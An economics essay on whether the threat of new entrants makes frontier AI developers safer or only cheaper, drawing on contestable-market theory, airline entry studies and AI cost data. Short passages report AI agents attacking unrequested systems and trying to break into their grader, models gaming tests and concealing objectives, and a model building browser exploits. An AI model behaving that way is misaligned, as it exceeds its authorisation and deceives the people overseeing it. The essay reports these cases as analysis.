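# Does the threat of new competitors make frontier AI developers safer, or only cheaper?

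## The question: what the threat of entry could do to price and to safety

A contestable market is one that firms can enter and leave so cheaply that the threat of new rivals limits what existing sellers can charge. The American economist William Baumol and his co-authors set out the idea in 1982, partly to explain why a firm with no rivals may still keep its prices low. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face some threat of this kind, and their prices have fallen steeply. The threat may not also make their models safer, because a rival that forces a developer to lower its prices may also force it to shorten its testing.

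Both pressures were visible in September 2026. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "pacing", which means developing more slowly than a company could so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported him. On 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. According to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, they were competing for businesses that had begun to watch their AI bills, and both faced pressure from cheaper rivals. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost about 40% less to run than the version it had released in July. Anthropic also said that it had put the model through its most rigorous alignment testing so far (testing whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and that outside groups had evaluated it. Customers could quickly confirm the price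 but had no comparable way to check the testing.

### The sellers and their possible rivals

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, the clearest cases are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, with Google closer to the top than at any time since February. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

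These companies mostly sell access to their models. A business connects its software to a model and pays by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Individuals and firms also buy subscriptions to chatbots and to coding agents, programs that write and run code over many steps. Prices change quickly. According to Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the sharpest cut came on 30 July 2026, when OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Woolf concludes from a chart OpenAI published that Luna would have lost to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, at the old price.

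An incumbent is a firm already selling in a market, and an entrant is a firm that could start selling in it. An entrant at the AI frontier might be a new laboratory, a large technology firm with its own data centres, such as Meta or Amazon, or a publisher of open-weight models. A new laboratory has to raise money for chips and researchers before it has anything to sell. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that fix how the model behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Chinese companies dominate this category, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

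Publishing a model's weights can bring in more than one entrant, because cloud companies can then run the model and sell access to it without having paid to train it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what customers had been sending through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March.

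The number of firms now in a market is a poor measure of how contestable it is. Suppose one airline flies a route, but any other airline could lease an aircraft, try the route for a season and return the aircraft. The first airline still has reason to keep fares down. Now suppose three firms sell a product, and a fourth would have to spend billions that it could never recover if it failed, which economists call a sunk cost. The three have less to fear from outsiders than the airline does, though they may still compete hard with each other. After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. That is a count of producers, whereas contestability depends on how quickly another company could enter and how much it would lose by trying.

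An AI market can also have few sellers and still be open to new ones. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that because training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, the market for the most capable models leans towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. They still urged competition authorities to keep the frontier contestable, which makes sense only if a market with one or two sellers can be open to a third.

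### Which kind of safety

Every buyer sees the price before paying and wants it lower. Safety covers several things, and some of them are neither visible to every buyer before paying nor wanted by every buyer. They differ in whether the buyer can see how safe the product is, and in whether any harm would fall on the buyer or on someone else. Hidden safety is safety effort that a buyer cannot observe before buying, and often cannot observe afterwards. External harm is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. These two distinctions give four combinations.

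| | Harm falls mainly on the buyer | Harm falls mainly on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer can see it** | Unreliable answers | Help given to an attacker |
| **Buyer cannot see it** | Leaked customer data | Loss of control of a model |

Unreliable answers are the closest thing here to an ordinary product quality problem. A company that uses a model to write software quickly finds out if the code fails, and it can easily switch to a competitor. Woolf points out that many coding tools let users change models with a toggle. Some users are slower to notice errors, though. A lawyer would spot an invented court case sooner than a tenant using a chatbot to fight an eviction.

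Leaked customer data also hurts the buyer, but the buyer learns about the security weakness late or never. A hospital can read a developer's terms on how long it keeps patient records, but it cannot see how well the developer guards its servers. Buyers do press developers on the terms they can read. Customers had complained about data sharing in the first releases of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and in September 2026 the company released versions meant to address the complaints, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

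A model can help an attacker harm people who have bought nothing from its developer. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. More than 200 million people use Firefox. Buyers can see some of a model's protection because a protected model refuses some requests, but honest buyers often find refusals a nuisance, and a buyer who is an attacker prefers the less safe product. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. In the same week, Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. The filter could have become more accurate or looser, and a customer who notices only the interruptions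 cannot tell which.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. As an example, Amodei cites a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet. That is a forecast from the head of a competing company, and others in the field would put the danger lower or further off.

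Much of the protection against loss of control operates inside the developer, where customers cannot see it. Two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Developers may not know how safe their products are either, and it is becoming harder for them to tell. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic admitted to investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

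The boundaries between the four are rough. A large bank can test for things that a single subscriber cannot, so one buyer may find a weakness that another misses. A data leak at a hospital harms patients as well as the hospital. Some of the risks that Bengio and colleagues call systemic, such as the effect of AI on jobs, depend little on how carefully any one developer tests, so they do not fit naturally in the table.

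### Rules on price and rules on safety

Governments regulate industries in two ways that people often confuse. Economic regulation limits what firms may charge and who may enter the market, while safety regulation sets rules for how safely firms must operate. In 1978 the United States passed a law that phased out federal control of airline fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and inspecting airlines as before. Most of the industries that governments "deregulated" in the following decades also lost their economic regulation and kept their safety regulation. Their accident records therefore show the effects of open entry when safety regulation remains in force.

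Frontier AI, by contrast, has little economic regulation to remove, because no American agency sets the price of a token or decides which company may train a model. There is little safety regulation either. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. In June 2026 Amodei asked the US government to require tests for risks including cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to reply that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

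That suspicion makes some economic sense. If a required test costs the same for every developer, it burdens a new laboratory more than an established one, so the safety rule partly limits entry. Vipra and Korinek asked antitrust authorities to keep the market open and also asked regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, arguing that sellers face less pressure when there are few of them.

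### Three possible answers

The threat of entry may push developers to improve safety just as it pushes them to cut prices. A developer whose model leaks data or misbehaves would lose customers to a rival, so it would spend on safety before the rival arrived. Amodei says Anthropic set out to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Or the threat may only keep prices down. Buyers would compare cost and visible quality, and rivals could not attract them with safety they can't see, so hidden safety would depend on other things, such as the law or managers' convictions. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (September 2026), Mills described developers shifting from competing to build the best model to competing on cost.

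Or the threat may speed up corner-cutting. In a race to the bottom, a developer that fears a faster rival would drop the tests that no customer will miss, and the rival would do the same, until all of them were worse off than if everyone had kept those tests. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) calls the present contest for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes.

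The answer may differ across the cells of the table. A rival could lead a developer to make its model's answers more reliable but weaken its internal safeguards in the same month.

### Four channels

The threat of entry can affect safety through price, what buyers can see, what a firm stands to lose, and the reward for being first.

The effect of a price cut on safety depends a lot on where the cut comes from. If a developer lowers its price by giving up profit, it has less money for safety research. If the model has become cheaper to run, the developer can charge less without reducing its safety budget. Both seem to have happened in 2026. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than its predecessor, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history.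 Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told *Fortune* that the price war was also making it harder for the two companies to make a profit. Woolf saw no sign that the cheaper models gave worse output, which is good evidence about unreliable answers but almost none about the other three cells.

A developer earns more by being careful only if buyers can tell that it is careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Buyers who cannot observe the safeguards or the testing will not pay extra for them unless someone trustworthy reports on what happens inside the company.

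An accident that closes a firm also wipes out what economists call its franchise value, the present value of the profits it expects to earn. If new competitors reduce those expected profits, the firm has less to lose, which weakens one motive for care. That motive is limited anyway, because a company can lose no more than it has, however much harm it causes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

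Vipra and Korinek judged that first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it released before its rivals, is high for large AI models but expensive to maintain. A developer that slows down alone gives this advantage to a rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to do the research that produces the next AI. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

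## How the threat of entry holds down price

Baumol developed the theory of contestable markets with John Panzar and Robert Willig. He had been advising AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, since 1966. According to *William Baumol and Contestability*, he developed the theory in the 1970s with economists at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and others later used it to argue for deregulation and to defend monopolies. AT&T had an obvious interest in the idea that a firm without rivals might still behave well, which is a reason to examine the theory's assumptions closely but doesn't make it wrong.

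### Hit-and-run entry

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one where entry is absolutely free and exit costs nothing. Free entry can still be expensive, but the entrant must have no disadvantage, so it can use the same technology as the incumbent and buyers think its product is just as good. Costless exit means that a firm has no sunk costs, because it can sell or reuse everything it bought, losing only ordinary wear and tear. Baumol also assumed that entrants decide whether to enter based on incumbents' prices before entry, which makes sense only if incumbents are slow to change their prices.

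In such a market an incumbent cannot charge more than its costs, including a normal return to its investors, for long. If it does, an entrant can set up with the same technology, charge slightly less, take the customers and earn almost the same profit. When the incumbent cuts its price, the entrant sells its equipment and leaves with its profit. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. An incumbent can remove the incentive for it only by charging a price that just covers its costs, even if it is the only seller.

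Waste attracts entrants in the same way. If an incumbent employs people it doesn't need, an entrant with a smaller staff can charge less. In Baumol's words, "any unnecessary cost, like any abnormal profit, constitutes an invitation to entry."

With two or more sellers, the theory predicts an even lower price, equal to the cost of making one more unit. To sell more than a lone incumbent, an entrant has to attract extra buyers by cutting the price for everyone. If there are two incumbents, it can take all the customers of one and a few of the other's with a tiny price cut, so any profit on an extra unit makes entry worthwhile. Baumol concluded that few sellers and a long absence of entry may be "signs of virtue, not of vice", as long as entry is free.

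### A market with one seller

Suppose buyers want 100 − P units a year when the price is P. A firm pays 900 a year to be in business, plus 10 for each unit it makes. The 900 is a fixed cost but not a sunk one. It could be the rent on a machine that the firm can return at any time.

With no threat of entry, the firm maximizes its profit, (P − 10)(100 − P) − 900, by setting the price P at 55. It sells 45 units, makes 45 on each, and has 1,125 left after paying the fixed cost.

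Now let anyone enter. An entrant that charges 54 sells 46 units, makes 44 on each, and earns 1,124 a year, almost the whole of the incumbent's profit. Another could do nearly as well at 53. Undercutting stops being worthwhile only when the margin on all the units sold just pays the fixed cost:

(P − 10)(100 − P) = 900

The equation holds at prices of about 21.5 and 88.5, but an entrant could easily undercut the higher one. At 21.5, the firm sells 78.5 units and earns only its normal return. The threat of entry has cut the price by more than half, even though there is still only one firm.

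Buyers would be worse off if a second firm entered and split the market. Each firm would have to pay its own 900 and, with half the sales, would need a price of 40 to cover its costs. This market is a natural monopoly, so the possible rival helps buyers more by staying out.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Suppose the firm can make its product safer by spending 5 more on each unit, but buyers cannot tell whether it has. The extra spending raises its unit cost to 15, so it needs a price of about 27.4 to break even. If the law made every firm spend the 5, the price would settle at that level. Buyers would pay almost 6 more than before, rather than 5, because the higher price reduces sales and spreads the fixed cost over fewer units.

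Without such a law, an entrant can skip the safety spending and charge 27. It sells 73 units and makes 341 a year. If the careful firm matches that price, it loses 24 a year. Other careless entrants can then push the price down to 21.5, where a careful firm would lose 393 a year and have to stop spending on safety or leave the market.

| Case | Price | Units sold a year | Profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
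| One seller, no threat of entry | 55 | 45 | 1,125 |
| Two sellers sharing the market, both breaking even | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| One seller under threat of entry | 21.5 | 78.5 | 0 |
| The same, if every firm must pay for safety | 27.4 | 72.6 | 0 |
| One careful seller, no threat of entry | 57.5 | 42.5 | 906 |

The threat of entry takes away a monopolist's profit, and it also takes away safety measures that buyers cannot perceive. An entrant only has to match what buyers perceive, and Baumol's definition refers to "perceived product quality". Spending on those measures raises a firm's price without making its product more attractive, so an entrant can leave them out and charge less.

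Buyers who could see how safe a product was might well pay for safety. If they valued it at 8 a unit, a careful firm could break even at about 26, which to them would be as good as paying 18 for the unsafe version. No careless firm could match that. If the harm falls on outsiders, visible safety may not be enough, because buyers would have to be willing to pay to protect strangers.

Protecting the firm from entry does not solve the problem either. A monopolist facing no threat of entry could pay for safety, charge 57.5 and still make 906 a year. But it would make 1,125 by skipping safety, so it would need a motive other than profit to be careful.

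### When some cost is sunk

Baumol described a case in which free entry does harm. Demand grows over time, and large plants cost less per unit of capacity than small ones. The cheapest plan is for one firm to build a plant now and extend it decades later. But the firm can't recover more than the cost of the first plant from that plant's output, or a competitor would build the same plant and charge less. It has to recover the cost of the extension from the extra units alone, and those are expensive because the extension is small. An entrant can then build one large plant and undercut the incumbent, although the industry ends up spending more than it needed to.

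Other economists challenged the assumptions. Martin Weitzman, in a 1983 comment in the *American Economic Review*, objected to assuming a fixed cost but no sunk cost. If the firm in the example can return the machine at any time, it need not rent it all year. If the machine is fast enough, the firm can rent it for a month, make a year's output and store it, paying 75 instead of 900. A small producer could then produce as cheaply as a large one, and there would be no natural monopoly for the threat of entry to restrain. Baumol, Panzar and Willig replied that this works only for goods that can be stored, unlike airline flights.

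William Shepherd argued in the same journal in 1984 that the theory needs an entrant big enough to replace the incumbent and an incumbent that barely reacts. But a firm losing all its customers will surely change its prices.

Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds had shown in 1983 how much the incumbent's price depends on the speed of that reaction. Suppose that an entrant in the example loses 100 when it leaves, perhaps because it spent the money on advertising. Entry is profitable only if the entrant earns more than 100 before the incumbent matches its price. If the incumbent takes a year to react, it can safely keep a profit of at most 100 a year, so it charges about 23. If it reacts in three months, it can keep 400 a year and charge about 28. If it reacts in one month, no entrant could recover the 100 even at the monopoly price of 55, so the incumbent can keep charging that price.

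An incumbent that can reprice overnight is protected even if entrants' sunk costs are tiny. In the example, a loss on leaving of just over 3, about a third of one per cent of the yearly fixed cost, would deter every hit-and-run entrant. Joseph Stiglitz argued in a 1987 Brookings paper on sunk costs and technological change that fierce competition after entry weakens the threat of entry. If a potential entrant expects a price war as soon as it arrives, it cannot recover even a small sunk cost, so it stays away and the incumbent can charge what it likes. Stiglitz was particularly concerned with research spending, which is sunk almost by definition, since a firm that fails cannot get it back.

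The theory's defenders replied that if incumbents take a given time to react, a small sunk cost changes the price only slightly (from 21.5 to 23 in the example), so nearly contestable markets should behave nearly as the theory predicts. They added that an entrant can sign up customers before it spends anything, so the incumbent's price cut comes too late. Baumol had also described perfect contestability as a benchmark that real markets rarely if ever meet, and acknowledged that he had left out entrants' fear that incumbents would respond by cutting prices.

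I think the critics are right about the general claim, but the defenders still have a narrower one. A threat of entry can hold down prices if the entrant has already paid most of its sunk costs for some other purpose, can get long contracts in advance, or faces incumbents that are slow to react. Sellers of AI models react quickly, as their price cuts in 2026 showed, and most of the money a new developer spends on training is sunk.

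These frictions protect the careful firm less than they protect the monopolist. An entrant that skips the safety spending has permanently lower costs, so it can stay in the market after the incumbent cuts its price. At a price of 27 it makes 341 a year and recovers its sunk cost of 100 in under four months, while the careful incumbent can match that price only at a loss. The incumbent could deter such an entrant by making clear that it would drop its own safety spending in a price war. A much larger sunk cost would also keep the entrant out.

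### Fares on routes that Southwest might enter

The effect of a threat of entry is hard to measure, because if the threat works there may be no entry to observe. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) measures it using the expansion of Southwest Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that grew one airport at a time. When Southwest opened at Washington Dulles in October 2006, it already served Cleveland but did not immediately fly between the two. The airlines on that route could see that Southwest was likely to enter. Southwest had an 18.5% chance of starting a route in any given quarter if it already operated at both ends, against 0.25% if it operated at only one.

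This is close to the best case for the theory, because Southwest already had staff and leased gates at both airports and could move the aircraft elsewhere if a new route failed.

Goolsbee and Syverson found 704 routes that Southwest had threatened in this way between 1993 and 2004, 533 of which it had entered by the end of that period. They compared each large airline's average fares on each route with its fares there two to three years before the threat, allowing for general changes in that airline's prices. By the quarter in which Southwest opened at the second airport, incumbents' fares were 17% lower. Where Southwest then waited at least three quarters to start flying the route, they were 24% lower. Once it had been flying the route for a while, they were 29% lower. More than half of the fall therefore came before Southwest sold any seats on the route.

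Falling costs at the airports Southwest chose probably explain little of the early fare cut. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the same airlines' fares on other routes from those airports as a control, the cut shrank only slightly, to 15%. Incumbents also didn't cut fares at neighbouring airports. For example, when Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway, fares from Chicago O'Hare didn't change.

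Why incumbents cut prices early is less clear. They may have hoped to keep Southwest out, or to build loyalty among their regular customers before it arrived. On 223 other routes, Southwest began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport, usually after announcing it, so incumbents had little hope of deterring it. They made no significant early cuts on those routes, which suggests that the cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry, but the data were too limited to show a reliable difference between the two groups of routes.

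In a perfectly contestable market, fares would have been low all along, so they would not have fallen when Southwest began operating at an airport, or again when it started flying the route. The threat of entry therefore lowered fares, but not as far as actual competition did.

Later data make the effect of the threat look weaker. In *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, Lawford (2025) repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2022 and found 78 threatened routes, nearly 60% of which became threatened when Southwest opened at two airports, Denver and Atlanta. Incumbents cut fares by 6–8% in the two quarters after the threat appeared, but that estimate was not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests. They cut fares by 16–18% after Southwest entered, a result that held in every version of the analysis. They also added seats, starting up to six quarters before Southwest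 opened at a route's second airport. Lawford suggests that incumbents had come to rely more on capacity than on price.

Other studies that Lawford reviews reach different conclusions about whether fares fall at all before entry. One, by Gayle and Wu, covered threats from any airline in 2007 and found that an additional potential entrant lowered fares by about 1%, while an additional actual entrant lowered them by 4.5%. The threat of entry probably lowers prices somewhat, by an amount that varies a lot with the entrant and the period, but less than actual entry does.

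### Punctuality under the same threat

*Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* (Prince and Simon, 2010) looks at how the same threat from Southwest affected whether incumbents' flights arrived on time. Incumbents became less punctual, both when Southwest entered and when it only threatened to, even though they might have been expected to improve to keep their passengers, especially since Southwest was one of the most punctual airlines.

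Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013) reports that the share of flights more than 15 minutes late rose from 18% to about 21%. Average travel time began to climb about a year before Southwest started flying the route and was eventually two minutes longer. On all three of the usual measures of delay, performance began to worsen before Southwest had opened at the second airport, so congestion from its own flights there cannot explain how the decline began.

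Prince and Simon considered two explanations for incumbents' worse punctuality. Incumbents may have been cutting costs to compete with Southwest on price, for example by leaving less slack in the schedule. Or they may have been giving up the passengers who cared most about punctuality and competing for the rest, which economists call differentiation. The 2010 draft favoured differentiation, partly because incumbents did not respond noticeably to Continental, an airline of average punctuality. By the published version (2015), Prince and Simon had examined more entrants and judged the evidence inconclusive. Punctuality got worse only when the entrant or possible entrant was a low-cost carrier (Southwest, JetBlue or AirTran). That pattern fits cost-cutting fairly well, though it doesn't rule out differentiation.

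If incumbents were cutting costs, they would have had at least as much reason to save on safety measures that passengers could not see. If they were differentiating, we can infer little about hidden safety from the result, because a firm cannot attract a particular group of customers with a quality that none of them can observe.

Lawford's finding about seats raises the possibility that airlines may also run late because they fit more flights into the same day, even if nobody has decided to economise on punctuality. I don't know of a test that separates this from deliberate cost-cutting on the routes that Prince and Simon studied.

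Other studies of airlines found conflicting effects on quality. Karbasi, Aghaie and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic operational response to newcomers*, followed 12 American airlines for 14 years and found that incumbents responded to entry by focusing on one operational priority, particularly cost, often at the expense of quality. According to Smith School of Business's *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*, Gil and Kim found that large American airlines responded to low-cost entrants and newly merged rivals with more flights and fewer delays and cancellations. Fang, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Competition and Quality*, found that flights from Beijing became more punctual after high-speed trains began competing with them. Passengers can easily compare how long a plane and a train take, so the airlines had a clear reason to improve. But passengers could also see that Southwest was punctual,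 so visibility alone doesn't explain why the results differ.

Punctuality is also a poor stand-in for safety. Passengers notice a late flight and can choose another airline next time, but they can't see whether a mechanic has skipped an inspection. Delays can even make flying safer, as when an airline holds a flight to check a faulty sensor. Federal rules also limited how far airlines could cut maintenance, while no comparable rule stopped them from running late. Accident records are better evidence about safety. Because AI developers' internal testing is still mostly voluntary, it may be more comparable to airline punctuality than to airline maintenance.

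## How open the market for frontier models is to new entrants

The market for the most capable AI models falls well short of Baumol's conditions for contestability, but the market for models a few months behind the leaders comes closer.

### What it costs to train a model

When people quote the cost of a frontier model, they usually mean the final training run, the long computation that produces the released model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks this cost using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

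An entrant would have to spend far more than the cost of a final training run, because a developer first runs many experiments and trains many trial models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

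| Developer | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough estimates, but all three companies spent most of the money on things other than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a leading model.

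The leaders' spending has since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests, a cost a new company would not face until it had customers. A one-gigawatt data centre of its own would require about $38 billion up front.

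### How much a failed entrant would lose

Chips keep much of their value as long as other companies want them. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, describes a deal in which SpaceX's xAI division rents more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A developer whose model sold badly could also rent out its chips if demand for AI was still strong. But if the model sold badly because demand had slumped, other developers would be trying to rent out their chips too.

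A company that rents its chips has none to resell if it leaves the market, and it may have promised to keep paying for them. Anthropic's prospectus sets out plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time. By contrast, the defenders of Baumol's theory imagined an entrant that signs up customers before spending money.

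A start-up cannot recover the money it spends on experiments and salaries, though a large company will sometimes pay to hire its team. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) calls such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". They reduce investors' losses when a start-up fails, but they also move its researchers to an established company.

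The trained model loses value fastest, because a better or cheaper one usually appears within months. Its developer has to earn back the cost before then or spend more to build the next model using what it learned.

### Chips, data and staff

An entrant to the AI market has to get chips before it can use the same technology as the incumbents, which Baumol assumed any entrant could do. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026) cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023 and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of the market for cloud computing. Those three cloud companies also develop models or have invested in companies that do, so an entrant may have to rent its chips from a competitor or a competitor's shareholder.

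Chips are also scarce. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand. Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. An entrant with a better and cheaper model could not take many of an incumbent's customers if it lacked the chips to serve them, so hit-and-run entry would be slow even if leaving the market cost nothing.

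This favors companies that already own chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of the world's AI computing power goes to uses other than frontier development. A cloud company could move some of its chips to training a model, as Southwest could move aircraft to a new route, but it would lose the rent customers pay for those chips.

At least one rich newcomer has entered the market successfully. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two models' answers. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the frontier was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. Few people can spend as much as Musk, who also owned a social network whose data xAI could use. The example is therefore better evidence that technology giants could enter the market than that start-ups could.

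A shortage of training data may increase developers' need for chips. Korinek and Vipra expected developers to run out of good public text soon, and they cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can use models to generate more training data, but that takes computing power. Chips also help developers recruit, because researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments. A newcomer usually has to hire from the leading developers and pay a premium.

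### How quickly followers catch up

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' scores on a combined test index. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year, but since April 2024 the lead has changed much more often. According to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had a model better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024. Raschka's figure for open-weight models in December 2026 suggests that followers still catch up in about three months.

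Followers can skip many of the experiments that the leader paid for. Denain and Wu note that followers learn from publications and rumours, can study how a leading model behaves, and know in advance that a result is possible. If this saves much money, followers should spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share would also fall to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle whether followers save much money this way.

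Distillation is a more direct shortcut. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole set would have cost about $390,000. Even ten times that amount would be small compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

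In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official said Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

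A follower can distill a stronger model only if it can get that model's outputs, so a developer that keeps its best model from the public slows copying, whatever its reason. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies because of the cybersecurity risk, and the OECD lists that decision as a possible source of unfair advantage for those companies.

Open-weight release makes entry even cheaper because other companies can both run and adapt the published model. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models were each available from at least ten companies.

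A developer that gives its model away usually benefits in some other way. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by publishing its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta's first Llama model was clearly behind the frontier in February 2023, and that publishing it was the only way to make it relevant.

### How easily customers switch

A software developer can sometimes switch models with one click, but most customers switch less than that would suggest. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. Each new model reached a stable level of use within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, users moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of comparable models from other companies hardly changed. The two Google releases seemed to attract mostly new use.

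Claude stayed popular even though it cost more than twice as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding test, 60.4% against 72.9%. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the test did not measure, or whether users preferred it out of habit or because their tools worked well with it.

Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter to measure how buyers respond to price when several companies run the same open-weight model. In Baumol's theory, a tiny price cut wins all the customers. On OpenRouter, a company that cut its price by 10% could expect to sell about 12% more tokens, so its revenue would rise by only about 1%. The estimate covers short-run changes, and more customers might switch over a year. It also partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which can choose the supplier for the customer.

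Larger firms also concentrate their use on one model. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of the firms that used several sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. Among the leading closed models, Azure sold mainly OpenAI's at the time, so the data would not include what a firm bought from Anthropic elsewhere.

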